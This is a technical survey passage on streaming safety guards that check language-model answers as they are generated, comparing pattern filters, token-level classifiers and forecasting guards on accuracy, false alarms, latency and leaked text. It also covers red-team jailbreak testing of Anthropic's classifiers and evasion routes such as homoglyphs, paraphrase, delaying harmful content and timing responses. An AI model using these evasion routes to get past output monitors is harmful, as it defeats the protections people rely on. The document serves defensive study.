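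Frost also tested the Python and TypeScript versions of the filter that his company uses. The tests covered 101,653 cases with the company's own rules and 100,345 with a public set of substitute rules. They included near misses by one letter, changes of case, and matching texts split in two at every possible position. In all 201,998 cases, both versions gave the same results as the full search.

Storing progress saves time mainly when chunks are small. For a 16,384-character answer in 64-character chunks, Frost's filter took about 30 milliseconds in total, while repeated searches with Python's built-in pattern matcher took 97. With 512-character chunks, the filter took 29 milliseconds and the repeated searches took 12. A service that releases text in large chunks can therefore keep using repeated searches, which are simpler.

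Exact matching is fast enough to run on every chunk, but a language model acting as judge is often too slow. Cisco says this is why its DefenseClaw software uses only pattern rules during streaming and leaves judgements about meaning to checks before or after generation.

But Frost's theorem guarantees only that the filter applies its rules correctly. Like any word list, the filter can block harmless text and miss a paraphrase. It would also miss "color" written with a Cyrillic "о", which looks the same but is a different character. Frost's company uses four such rules in production, and he presents them as a backstop to a learned guard that can account for paraphrase and context.

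## How well can harm be recognised in an unfinished answer?

A learned guard has to estimate what a text means, whereas Frost's filter matches exact patterns. During streaming, the guard has to make that estimate from unfinished text. Most classifiers learn from complete answers, so they judge the first 40 words of an answer as though nothing followed. For example, an article about preventing overdoses may begin with how overdoses happen, and the classifier would judge that alarming part without the advice on prevention that follows.

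### The training gap

Yu and colleagues measured the effect on StreamSafe, a dataset they built for their own guard, SentGuard. The test portion contains 683 safe answers and 517 unsafe or doubtful ones, and includes the models' reasoning as well as their final text. Each guard judged the first piece of an answer, then the first two pieces, and so on to the end. Yu and colleagues call the pieces sentences, but their software also splits at commas, so a piece is about ten tokens long. A safe answer counted as a false alarm if the guard flagged it at any point.

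| Guard | F1 score on complete answers | Highest false positive rate that fits this score | Safe answers flagged at some point during streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 91.8 | about 14% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | 95.3 | about 7% | 45.4% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 95.4 | about 7% | 45.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 91.0 | about 15% | 27.1% |

The third column follows from the second. WildGuard's score of 95.4 on complete answers means it wrongly flagged at most about 50 of the 683 safe ones. On streamed text, it wrongly flagged about 300 of them.

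Li and colleagues found the same gap with their own classifiers. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to classify complete answers, then had each model classify the unfinished answer after every token. The false positive rate rose from 3.2% to 12.4% for the smallest model, from 1.9% to 20.8% for the middle one and from 6.7% to 36.8% for the largest.

When judging partial text, the largest model seems to have recognised a dangerous topic early and flagged the answer for that, even when the answer went on to refuse. About two thirds of the answers to harmful prompts in the dataset are harmful, compared with fewer than 2% of the answers to harmless prompts. A rule that flagged every answer to a harmful prompt, without reading the answer, would catch 98.8% of the harmful answers and wrongly flag 37.5% of the harmless ones. The largest model did almost the same on partial text, catching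 98.4% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagging 36.8% of the harmless ones.

Training a guard only on complete answers can also make it slow to flag harm. Yu and colleagues trained one version of SentGuard only on complete answers and another on both complete and partial ones. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, the first version flagged 61.3% of unsafe answers within two pieces, and the second flagged 88.7%. Adding partial answers to the training moved the average position of the first flag from the ninth piece to between the second and third.

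### Repeated testing

Some of the false alarms come from the sheer number of checks, because a single wrong flag is enough to interrupt a safe answer. If each check wrongly flags harmless text with probability a, and the errors are independent, the share of safe answers that n checks interrupt is

1 − (1 − a)^n

At an error rate of a = 0.5% per check, 20 checks interrupt 9.5% of safe answers. A guard that checked each of 300 tokens at the same rate would interrupt 78%. To interrupt only 1%, it would need an error rate of about 0.003% per token.

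Real checks cover much of the same text, so they tend to be right or wrong together. This normally puts the true figure between 0.5% and 9.5%, with the errors concentrated on certain answers. For example, a guard may flag a lecture on the history of poisons at many points but a cake recipe at none.

One remedy is to require more than one flag before stopping. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard that judges every token, acts only when it flags two tokens in a row. If errors were independent, this rule would reduce the 9.5% to about 0.05%. The real gain is smaller, because a word that causes a false flag at one token is still in the text when the guard checks the next. The rule therefore removes isolated false flags but not repeated ones. It also delays every correct stop by one check, which is trivial for a guard that checks tokens but can let through another whole sentence for one that checks sentences.

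Li and colleagues instead count flagged tokens over the whole answer and stop generation when the total reaches k. As they raised k, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low k for a children's service and a higher one for customer support. The drawback of a running total is that false flags accumulate in long answers. A guard that wrongly flagged 0.5% of tokens would produce about ten flags in a harmless answer of 2,000 tokens.

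A guard could also average its recent scores. Suppose it stops the answer when the mean of the last five scores exceeds 0.5, and harmless text usually scores 0.1. A single mistaken score of 0.9 raises the mean only to 0.26, so the answer continues. If the text has turned harmful and every new score is 0.9, the mean passes 0.5 at the third harmful check. Averaging therefore prevents the false alarm but delays a correct stop by two checks.

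### Teaching a guard where harm begins

To teach a guard to read partial text, which none of these rules does, developers need training examples that show which partial answers are already harmful. People often disagree about exactly which word makes an answer harmful, so Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, had people mark the first harmful sentence in their test answers instead of the first harmful token. Developers of streaming guards mostly label their training data automatically.

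Li and colleagues labelled individual words as harmful or harmless for 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers. They first tried comparing the word probabilities of a safety-trained model and an uncensored one, then asking a strong model to pick out the harmful words, but neither method gave sensible labels. They settled on a simple rule in which a language model marks the harmful sentences, and software labels the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful and all other words as harmless. The rule is crude, since it labels "kitchen" as harmful if the word occurs in a sentence about making a weapon.

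Their guard, the streaming content monitor (SCM), learns from these token labels and from a label for the whole answer. A third term in the training loss ties the two together:

−log(1 − a + a·b)

Here a is the estimated probability that the whole answer is harmful, and b is the highest harm score of any single token. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the loss is 1.66, because the guard gives the whole answer a high probability of harm but gives no token a high harm score. If b rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. Without this term, the middle-sized SCM's macro F1 score, the average of its F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers, fell from 97.9 to 92.5.

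All three sizes of SCM scored above 95, about as well as classifiers that read the complete answer. On average, SCM flagged harmful answers after 18% of their tokens, and it flagged about half of them within the first 10%. It has to check safe answers to the end, because harm could still appear later.

Qwen3Guard-Stream's developers used two tests to find the token at which an answer becomes harmful. First, they cut a harmful answer after a given token and had several models continue it. If a classifier judged at least 85% of the completed answers unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate. This test alone would mark some tokens too early, because models may continue a harmless opening harmfully, so another model judged only the text up to that token, with instructions not to guess what came next. The first token flagged by both tests became the boundary, and every token from there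 on received the label of the whole answer, either unsafe or controversial.

The finished guard labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe. In nearly 86% of 813 harmful answers, its first flag fell inside the sentence that people had marked. Harm was harder to detect in reasoning text because it is long and informal. In about 67% of 569 examples that included such text, the guard flagged harm within the first 128 tokens. Averaged over seven English test sets, the streaming guards scored about two to three F1 points below the versions that read the complete answer.

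SentGuard checks at the end of each piece, where the text is more likely to make sense. Yu and colleagues cut each unsafe training answer at up to two points before the harm begins and up to three soon after. They labelled the earlier cuts safe and the later ones unsafe, to train the guard to distinguish an answer that is approaching harm from one that has reached it. Versions built on base models of 3 billion to 30 billion weights differed by less than one percentage point on StreamSafe.

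On average across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two pieces, or roughly 20 tokens, and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 69.6% and wrongly flagged 9.3%. The lead varied widely by test. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard caught 88.7% within two pieces and Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 52.8%, with similar false positive rates. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe answers on sensitive-sounding topics, SentGuard caught 92.3% and Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 89.7%, but SentGuard had a slightly higher false positive rate. The largest lead, 89.8% against 36.9%, was on SentGuard's own test set.

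### Forecasting the rest of the answer

StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues developed, doesn't look for the point where harm begins. It predicts how harmful the answer is likely to become. For a prompt x and the first t tokens of an answer, y_≤t, the guard estimates

R(x, y_≤t) = E[ J(x, y_≤t + z) ], where z ~ q(· | x, y_≤t)

Here z is a possible continuation, q gives the probability of each continuation, J is a judge's harm score from 0 to 1 for the completed answer, and E is the average over continuations. R resembles one minus the safety value that Einbinder and colleagues use to filter tokens.

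Nobody can calculate this average exactly, because the number of possible continuations is enormous. Kavumba and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They take a partial answer, have four language models write four continuations each, and score the 16 completed answers with Qwen3Guard. The average becomes the training target:

R̂ = (1/16) · Σ J(x, y_≤t + z_m)

If 12 completed answers score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75. StreamGuard learns to predict this target from the partial answer alone, so it doesn't have to generate continuations when in use. For the last token of a training answer, the target is the answer's actual label.

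With sampling, an opening "The" gets a low target if most continuations are harmless. If developers instead labelled every part of a harmful answer as harmful, a guard would learn that "The" is dangerous whenever it opens such an answer. Labelling about every eighth token worked nearly as well as labelling more densely. Developers can also reuse the targets for a guard that divides text into tokens differently, because the targets belong to stretches of text.

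Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream on the 813 harmful answers from the Qwen developers. A stop counted as on time if it came by the end of the first harmful sentence. They measured the false positive rate on a separate set.

| Result, 8-billion-weight guards | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped on time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Stopped late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
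| Missed | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 4.5% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard stopped about 22 more answers on time without raising more false alarms, so its advantage did not come from flagging everything sooner.

Developers can make the forecast more pessimistic by using the worst of the 16 scores as the target instead of the average. This raised the share of answers stopped on time to 95.1%, but also the false positive rate to 6.8%. Using the best score lowered both, to 82.5% and 4.1%.

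The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. The guard stopped 93.8% of answers on time when only Llama 3 8B wrote them, and 85.9% when only Qwen2.5 7B did. StreamGuard therefore learns how those models tend to continue an answer, and the model it protects may behave differently. If developers have trained that model to break off a harmful answer it has started, a forecast based on other models will overestimate the risk.

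### Using what an existing guard already knows

Token labels and sampled continuations take a lot of work to produce, and developers may have to produce them again when their policy changes. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use neither in *NExT-Guard*. They reason that a classifier for complete answers must build up evidence of harm as it reads, so the harm should be detectable in its internal states before the answer ends.

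They read those states with a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's internal state into a much longer list of features, most of them zero at any moment. A single feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as violence. To find the relevant features, Fang and colleagues run complete safe and unsafe examples through the classifier, record each feature's highest value in each example, and calculate

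s_j = (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) / (σ_unsafe + σ_safe)

for every feature j, where μ is the mean of those values and σ their standard deviation. A high score means that the feature is reliably stronger in unsafe text. NExT-Guard typically keeps the top 32 features. During streaming, it multiplies each feature's current value by s_j, adds up the results and stops the answer if the sum passes a threshold. The only labels it needs are for whole examples.

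NExT-Guard reads the internal states of the guard, so it works with text from any model, unlike the activation probes that Anthropic has tested.

On three sets of answers, NExT-Guard averaged an F1 score of 84.3, against 77.0 for the best competing streaming guard, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. The entire lead comes from one set, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 63.7. NExT-Guard was 3.4 points behind on one of the other sets and 0.2 points ahead on the other. Other guards also score poorly on SafeRLHF, including the one whose states NExT-Guard reads, so the set's labels may follow an unusual policy that NExT-Guard could have learned from its examples.

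*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check to an existing streaming guard. When the guard flags an answer, a version of the same model with a small set of extra weights runs a slower check. This version summarises how the answer will probably continue, reasons about the answer as a whole, and gives a verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both checks find it unsafe. To train the second check, the developers had GPT-4o write such summaries for truncated answers and discarded those that did not match the real continuation.

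In a test with GPT-4o writing the answers, FreoStream wrongly refused 7.2% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 28.4% for the original guard, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream. The success rate of four kinds of jailbreak also fell, from 17.2% to 12.5%, because of a separate change to the first guard's training. FreoStream's second check can only overrule the first guard's alarms, so it cannot catch anything that guard missed. Without the second check, wrongful refusals returned to 28.7% and jailbreak success hardly changed, at 12.0%, so the check prevented most of the false alarms while letting through very few additional attacks.

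When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers, the improvement was smaller, from 19.4% to 9.4%. In one of the four collections, FreoStream still wrongly refused 24% of requests. The second check may also write up to 1,024 tokens before it reaches a verdict, while the answer continues.

### What the tests measure

Kavumba and colleagues note that the first sentence is the harmful one in 91% of their 813 timing cases. A perfect judge that read only the first sentence of each answer would stop 91% of them on time, close to StreamGuard's 92.6%. The harm begins later in only about 73 answers, and these are the cases where a service most needs a guard that checks beyond the first sentence.

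StreamGuard flagged harm late or not at all in about 60 of the 813 answers. The published totals don't show how many of these failures were among the 73 answers in which harm begins later. Its failure rate on those 73 would be about 7% if the failures were spread evenly across all 813 answers, and about 80% if they were all among the 73.

An attacker can easily delay the harmful part of an answer, for example by asking for a harmless essay first and the dangerous instructions at the end. Jailbreak tests cover this only if they include such requests.

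According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), almost all the harmful answers in typical datasets are harmful from the start, so a guard can do well by reading only the prompt. In the data Li and colleagues used, only 160 of about 12,800 harmful answers follow a harmless prompt. To address this problem, HaloGuard 2.0's developers trained their guard on about 585,000 answers, with every unsafe answer labelled token by token from the point where the harm begins. About 106,000 of the answers are counterfactuals, which are altered examples meant to correct the guard's mistakes.

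*HaloGuard 2.0* also identifies two errors that occur only in streaming. A guard may stop an answer that would have remained safe, or it may recognise harm only after the reader has received it. Common measures often miss the first error. On the timing set, a guard that flagged every answer at its first token would be on time in all 813 cases, because every answer is unsafe and an early stop counts as on time. SentGuard's main measure has the same weakness, because it counts pieces from the start of the answer rather than from the start of the harm. If the harm begins in the fifth piece, a flag in the second counts as a success, whether the guard detected signs of the coming harm or reacted only to the topic.

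Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same guard. Qwen3Guard-Stream often reacted too slowly in Yu and colleagues' tests, but Fang and colleagues found that it reacted too early. They had people mark the first harmful token in 300 answers, and both Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM tended to stop answers before that token. NExT-Guard's stops were distributed much like the human marks. This is some of the best evidence on premature stops, but Fang and colleagues chose answers in which the harmful words were easy to locate. They also compared overall distributions, which can match even if a guard stops some answers too early and others too late.

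Most of these comparisons come from a guard's own developers, often on test sets they built. StreamSafe's training and test portions use the same harm categories and divide text in the same way, which favours SentGuard. Li and colleagues tested SCM on a held-out tenth of the dataset that trained it, so its scores may not carry over to other material. Three of the guards also depend on Qwen3Guard, which scored the continuations used to train StreamGuard and supplied token labels for FreoStream, while NExT-Guard uses a Qwen3Guard model's internal states. If Qwen3Guard misses some kind of harm, these three may well miss it too.

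A more informative test would use pairs of answers that begin identically and then diverge, with one becoming harmful and the other giving safe advice. The point of divergence would vary across pairs. A guard that relied only on the prompt or the topic would classify both answers the same way and get one wrong.

### Detection or forecasting?

Qwen3Guard-Stream and SentGuard are trained to flag text that is already harmful, while StreamGuard can stop an answer before anything harmful appears. Kavumba and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instruction yet, and most continuations would supply one, but it could also continue harmlessly with "understand why the police will arrest you".

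Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unfinished answers a 0.8 probability of becoming harmful, and 80 of them would be harmful if completed while the other 20 would be harmless. Stopping all 100 prevents the 80 harmful answers but also cuts off the 20 harmless ones. Even a perfect forecaster can't avoid this, because nothing distinguishes the two groups at that point. A detector can instead wait until the harmful answers diverge from the harmless ones.

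Whether waiting is dangerous depends on how the service releases text. If it holds each chunk until the check is complete, a detector can withhold the first harmful chunk, and the reader receives only a harmless opening. A forecast then mainly saves computation on text that nobody will receive. If the service sends text immediately, the detector reacts only after the harmful text has been sent, so an earlier warning is more useful. Forecasting also helps when each part of an answer is harmless but the combination is dangerous. For example, if the last ingredient in a list makes it dangerous, a detector can withhold that ingredient, but the reader already has the others.

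A stop based on a forecast of harm is harder to justify to the user than one based on detection, because the withheld text may contain no offending passage for a reviewer to find. To check whether the stop was right, the reviewer would have to let the model finish the answer, probably several times. A user who appealed would also have nothing in the text to prove that the stop was wrong.

When the forecast score is high, a service can hold back more text or start a slower check like FreoStream's, and end the answer only if harm appears. In the example of 100 answers, the 20 harmless ones would then reach the reader late but complete, provided the detector judged them correctly.

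## How much delay does each check add, and how much harmful text gets out first?

The delay a check adds and the amount of harmful text that gets out before it acts depend mainly on how fast the model writes, how long the check takes and how much text the service checks at a time.

### One answer, seven arrangements

Suppose a model produces its first token 0.4 seconds after a request and then writes 50 tokens a second, and its answer is 600 tokens long. A check on the prompt takes 0.1 seconds and a check on the output takes 0.15 seconds. The service checks the output in chunks of 50 tokens.

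Safety training adds no separate check, so the first text still appears after 0.4 seconds. A prompt filter that runs before the model delays the first text to 0.5 seconds. The service can avoid this delay by starting the filter and the model together, because the filter finishes well before the first token is ready. SelfDefend, one of the guards that Wang and colleagues tested, works this way. Running both together wastes some computation on the prompts that the filter blocks.

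With synchronous checking, the reader waits for the whole first chunk and its verdict:

first text = t₀ + n/v + c

where t₀ is the time to first token, n the number of tokens in a chunk, v the model's speed and c the time a check takes. For 50-token chunks, this gives 0.4 + 1 + 0.15 = 1.55 seconds. For 200-token chunks, it gives 4.55 seconds. A finished-answer check treats the whole answer as a single chunk of 600 tokens, so nothing appears for 12.55 seconds.

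| Arrangement | First text | Last text | Most harmful text released |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.4 s | 12.4 s | 600 tokens |
| Prompt filter, run first | 0.5 s | 12.5 s | None if it blocks the prompt, otherwise 600 tokens |
| Asynchronous, 50-token chunks | 0.4 s | 12.4 s | About 57 tokens |
| Asynchronous, 200-token chunks | 0.4 s | 12.4 s | About 207 tokens |
| Synchronous, 50-token chunks | 1.55 s | 12.55 s | None |
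| Synchronous, 200-token chunks | 4.55 s | 12.55 s | None |
| Finished-answer check before release | 12.55 s | 12.55 s | None |

For the output checks, the last column assumes that the guard recognises harm in the first chunk that contains any.

The last three arrangements finish delivering the answer at the same time and differ only in when the reader can start. A person reading 250 tokens a minute takes 12 seconds to read the first 50-token chunk, and by then the rest of the answer has arrived. For a program that needs the complete answer, checking it after generation adds only 0.15 seconds.

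### When later chunks stall

Because the model keeps writing during each synchronous check, the reader gets the first chunk at 1.55 seconds, the second at 2.55 and the third at 3.55, which matches the model's own pace. This holds as long as a check takes no longer than the writing of a chunk:

c ≤ n/v

Here a check takes 0.15 seconds and a chunk takes one second to generate. If a check took 1.5 seconds and the guard could check only one chunk at a time, the chunks would queue and the last text would appear after 19.4 seconds.

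The same condition sets a minimum chunk size. The model writes 7.5 tokens during a check, so chunks need at least 8 tokens to avoid a stall. With 8-token chunks, the first text would appear sooner, at 0.71 seconds, but the guard would run 75 times instead of 12, creating more chances for a false alarm.

Yu and colleagues estimated this effect for their own guard, which takes an average of 36 milliseconds per check. They simulated answers that averaged 160 tokens and were delivered in 16 chunks. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds in total. When the checks overlapped with generation, they added 36 milliseconds in total at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second, because only the last check ran after the model had finished writing. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote each chunk slightly faster than the guard could check it, and the total delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

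The simulation used an average check time, so it doesn't cover a busy guard that slows down for a few seconds. In the illustrative service, a guard that handled one chunk at a time could keep up with six answers at once. With a seventh, it would need 1.05 seconds of checking for every second of generation, and the queue would grow.

### How much text gets out

With asynchronous checking, exposure is greatest when the harm begins with the first token of a chunk. The model sends the rest of the chunk before the check starts, and it keeps sending while the check runs:

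exposure = n + v·c = 50 + 7.5

At most 57 whole tokens of harmful text get out. If the harm begins at the last token of a chunk, only about 8 get out, and the average over all starting points is about 33. Halving the chunk size would reduce the maximum by 25 tokens, while halving the check time would reduce it by only about 4.

Fifty-seven tokens is roughly 40 English words, too few for most technical procedures but enough for a home address or a one-line command that deletes files.

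More harmful text gets out if the guard recognises harm late. Li and colleagues' guard flagged harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. If a 600-token answer is harmful from the first word, a guard with that average would flag it at token 108, in the third chunk. A synchronous service would have released the first two chunks, or 100 tokens, and would withhold the third. An asynchronous service would have released all three chunks plus 7 tokens written during the check, or 157 tokens.

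The difference between the two services is again 57 tokens. Synchronous checking releases no text while a chunk fills or a verdict is pending, so harmful text gets out only through a detection error. If the guard never detects the harm, both services release all 600 tokens.

A person may not have read all the text that has arrived. The middle of the example answer reaches the screen after about 6.4 seconds, when someone reading 250 tokens a minute has read only about 25. If the service controls the chat window and clears it quickly, that reader may never see the harmful part, though someone who skims ahead still might.

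### The cost of reading the answer again

A guard that starts from the beginning at every check reads 50 tokens, then 100, then 150, and so on up to 600. For an answer of N tokens in chunks of n, the total is

N(N/n + 1)/2

or 3,900 tokens here, to check an answer of 600. With 8-token chunks, the total rises to 22,800. Long answers are worse, because the total grows with the square of the length. A 6,000-token answer in 50-token chunks would require 363,000 tokens of reading. If the guard also rereads a 2,000-token prompt at each of 12 checks, that adds another 24,000.

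The key-value cache that reduces the compute needed for self-assessment also lets a separate guard avoid nearly all of this rereading. The guard then reads the 600 tokens once, but it needs memory for the stored results of every answer in progress. *Prefix Probing* (2025) notes that widely used serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang support such reuse.

A guard can also save work by reading less. With 200-token chunks and NVIDIA's default 50-token overlap, three checks read 700 tokens in total, without any stored results. But the guard then misses connections between distant parts of the answer.

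Stopping a harmful answer early saves the compute needed to generate the rest. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the guard first flagged harmful answers as unsafe after 5% to 27% of the text, depending on the test set, which saved 64 to 451 tokens per harmful answer. However, this doesn't offset the compute the guard uses. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, even the largest saving averages less than half a token per answer, and the guard has to process every token of the other 999.

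In Frost's timings on 16,384 characters of harmless text, the pattern filter's stored progress loses its advantage as the chunks grow.

| Characters per chunk | Stored progress | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.8 ms | 769.5 ms |
| 32 | 31.4 ms | 192.7 ms |
| 64 | 30.2 ms | 96.6 ms |
| 128 | 29.6 ms | 48.4 ms |
| 512 | 29.4 ms | 12.4 ms |

Repeated search takes about half as long each time the chunk size doubles, so the two methods should be equally fast with chunks of around 200 characters, or 50 tokens. With 64-character chunks, a reader wouldn't notice the delay from either method, since 96.6 milliseconds over 256 chunks is about 0.4 milliseconds per chunk. The difference matters mainly to an operator who pays for processor time on thousands of answers at once.

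### Measured speeds of learned guards

Kavumba and colleagues measured how quickly guards that judge every token can keep up with a model. They divided the guard's time per decision, r, by the model's time per token, g. The number of extra tokens sent before a decision takes effect is then

⌈r/g⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. A check of 150 milliseconds and a model that takes 20 milliseconds per token give a ratio of 7.5 and 7 extra tokens, as in the illustration.

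The guards took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision on Nvidia's H100 chips. Llama 3 8B took 9.8 milliseconds to write a token, and the 70-billion-parameter version took 99.2. Each guard could therefore decide before the next token was written, so no more tokens would go out after a decision to stop. But the token that triggers the decision has already gone out, and the tests counted an answer as unsafe only after two unsafe verdicts in a row, so at least two flagged tokens would reach the reader. The largest guard also took 97% as long to decide as the smaller model took to write a token, so a slight slowdown could let another token out.

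*HaloGuard 2.0* reports that its guard uses 0.37 milliseconds of computing time per token for each answer when it checks 64 answers at once on one H100. That is each answer's share of the step, but every answer has to wait for the whole step, which takes about 24 milliseconds. A step for a single answer takes 22.2 milliseconds, so checking the other 63 adds less than 2 milliseconds. Even the single-answer step is slightly too slow for a model that writes a token every 20 milliseconds. If the guard took one token at a time, it would be about 1.3 seconds behind by the end of a 600-token answer, though it could catch up by reading several tokens in one step.

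*HaloGuard 2.0* has a tenth as many parameters as Kavumba and colleagues' largest guard, but each of its steps takes more than twice as long on the same type of chip. The serving software probably explains much of the difference, so a guard's size is a poor predictor of the delay it adds.

*AERIC* (2026) gives much higher figures. When Qwen3-8B answered 63 harmful prompts, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream increased the average response time by 79%. ShieldGemma and WildGuard, two classifiers designed for finished answers that the researchers ran repeatedly on the growing text, increased it by 159% and 217%. Increases this large suggest that the model and the guard took turns instead of running at the same time. A monitor that reads the answering model's internal states added only 2.3%.

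The survey by Wang and colleagues measured total response time with and without each guard, using Llama 3 8B. On harmless requests, most guards added at most about half a second. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, was among the slowest. Guards that can check either the prompt or the answer always added more delay when they checked the answer. Some prompt checks reduced the average response time under attack, because the model doesn't answer blocked prompts.

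For someone watching a stream, the main drawback of checking the finished answer is the wait for the first words, which total response time doesn't measure. In the illustration, such a check adds only 0.15 seconds to the total but delays the first words by 12 seconds. Total response time may also make guards with many false alarms look better than they are, since wrongly blocking a harmless request ends it early. One version of SelfDefend added almost no delay but wrongly flagged 22% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

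### How readers respond to waiting

According to traditional design guidelines, a computer's response feels immediate if it arrives within 0.1 seconds and preserves the user's train of thought if it arrives within about a second. After about 10 seconds, the user's attention drifts. By these thresholds, checking each 50-token chunk synchronously causes a slight interruption, and checking only the finished answer risks losing the reader's attention.

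People may be more patient with language models. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in the United States complete writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o. Each participant waited the same time for the first token of every response (2, 9 or 20 seconds), and the text then streamed at 25 tokens a second.

The length of the wait had no detectable effect on how many prompts people wrote or how often they copied text. Unexpectedly, participants rated answers as more thoughtful after a wait of 9 seconds (6.09 on a seven-point scale) or 20 seconds (6.11) than after 2 seconds (5.76). They also found answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2.

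About a quarter of participants noticed a 2-second delay, about two thirds a 9-second delay and about four fifths a 20-second delay. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 45% said it made little or no difference, 31% took it as a sign that the model was thinking, and 14% suspected a technical fault. Only 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive, although such comments became more common as the wait grew.

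These results suggest that many people would tolerate a delay of several seconds. But the participants were paid to finish the tasks and couldn't switch to a faster service. The shortest wait was 2 seconds, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would notice the difference between 0.4 and 1.55 seconds. It also doesn't cover uses where people react to every few words, such as code completion or spoken conversation. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which an extra half-second per action made people explore data less thoroughly.

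The added delay also matters less when the model is already slow. Tan and colleagues included the 20-second wait because models that reason before answering can take that long. For such a model, synchronous 50-token chunks would add about 6% to the wait for the first text.

### When to give up streaming

If a guard can recognise harm as soon as it appears, checking synchronous chunks protects the reader as well as checking the finished answer, and the reader can start 11 seconds sooner. Giving up streaming is worthwhile only if seeing the complete text improves the verdict. In Kavumba and colleagues' comparison on six sets of answers, their 8-billion-parameter streaming guard had an average F1 score of 81.9, and a Qwen guard of the same size that reads complete answers scored 83.6. This 1.7-point gain is small for an 11-second wait, but such test sets contain few answers that become harmful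 only near the end, where the complete text should help most.

A service can reserve the long wait for requests that look risky. Suppose the prompt filter sends 2% of requests to a finished-answer check and lets the rest stream with asynchronous checks. The average wait for the first text is then about 0.74 seconds, compared with 1.65 seconds if every request goes through the filter and its answer is then checked synchronously in 50-token chunks. The 2% sent to the finished-answer check wait more than 12 seconds, though most of those requests are probably harmless. If the filter flags 80% of the requests that lead to harmful answers, up to 57 tokens of harmful text can still reach the user from each of the other 20%, even when the output guard detects it quickly.

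According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may also delay streaming to run additional checks when a user appears to be violating its policies. Streaming begins if the answer passes; otherwise the user receives no tokens. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes extra checks that can slow answers in ChatGPT, the company's programming tool Codex and its API. The page states that a notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

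Another option is to hold back only the parts of an answer that could do the most damage. Cisco's software streams ordinary text with periodic scans but holds tool calls until it has inspected them. Holding a tool call adds little delay, since the receiving program usually can't act on half of one. By default, the software also holds the first 1,024 bytes of ordinary text, or the whole answer if it is shorter. At 50 tokens a second, a longer English answer would start to appear after roughly five and a half seconds.

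Delaying only some answers makes response times less predictable, and Tan and colleagues cite research suggesting that this can reduce people's confidence in a system. A visible explanation may help. In another study they cite, a message such as "Analyzing your request..." increased trust, and OpenAI advises developers to show a loading symbol during its checks. Attackers can also time the responses to learn which wordings trigger the extra check.

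## What did Anthropic's classifier tests show about where to look?

Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic tested classifiers at several intervention points against one kind of threat, people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its first system checked prompts and answers separately. Its second system read them together and added an activation probe.

### Separate checks on prompts and answers

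In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. The list for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training wrote prompts and answers for each category, and software translated and reworded them and added known jailbreak techniques. Developers can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples.

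Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material, one for prompts and one for streamed answers. The answer classifier did not receive the prompt, and after every token it estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful.

About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking an early version, for rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field. This is especially dangerous because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner needs reliable help with most of them. No attack got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which is far too much for a usable product.

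The researchers traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a bug in the serving software's transport layer. The classifier correctly flagged the answer, but the bug let up to 128 more tokens through afterward.

The researchers then replayed a sample of the attacks with different protections in place.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
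| Safety training and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The prompt classifier stopped most of the attacks that got past the training, and the answer classifier stopped most of the rest. The table doesn't show how well the answer classifier would have done alone. It is also weak evidence about safety training in general, because participants had written these prompts to get past the classifiers. Many had reworded the questions so heavily that even the unprotected model gave nothing harmful.

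For a practical version, Sharma and colleagues used smaller classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 19, or 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Nearly all of that was for reading prompts, which averaged about 19,300 tokens, compared with 600 for answers.

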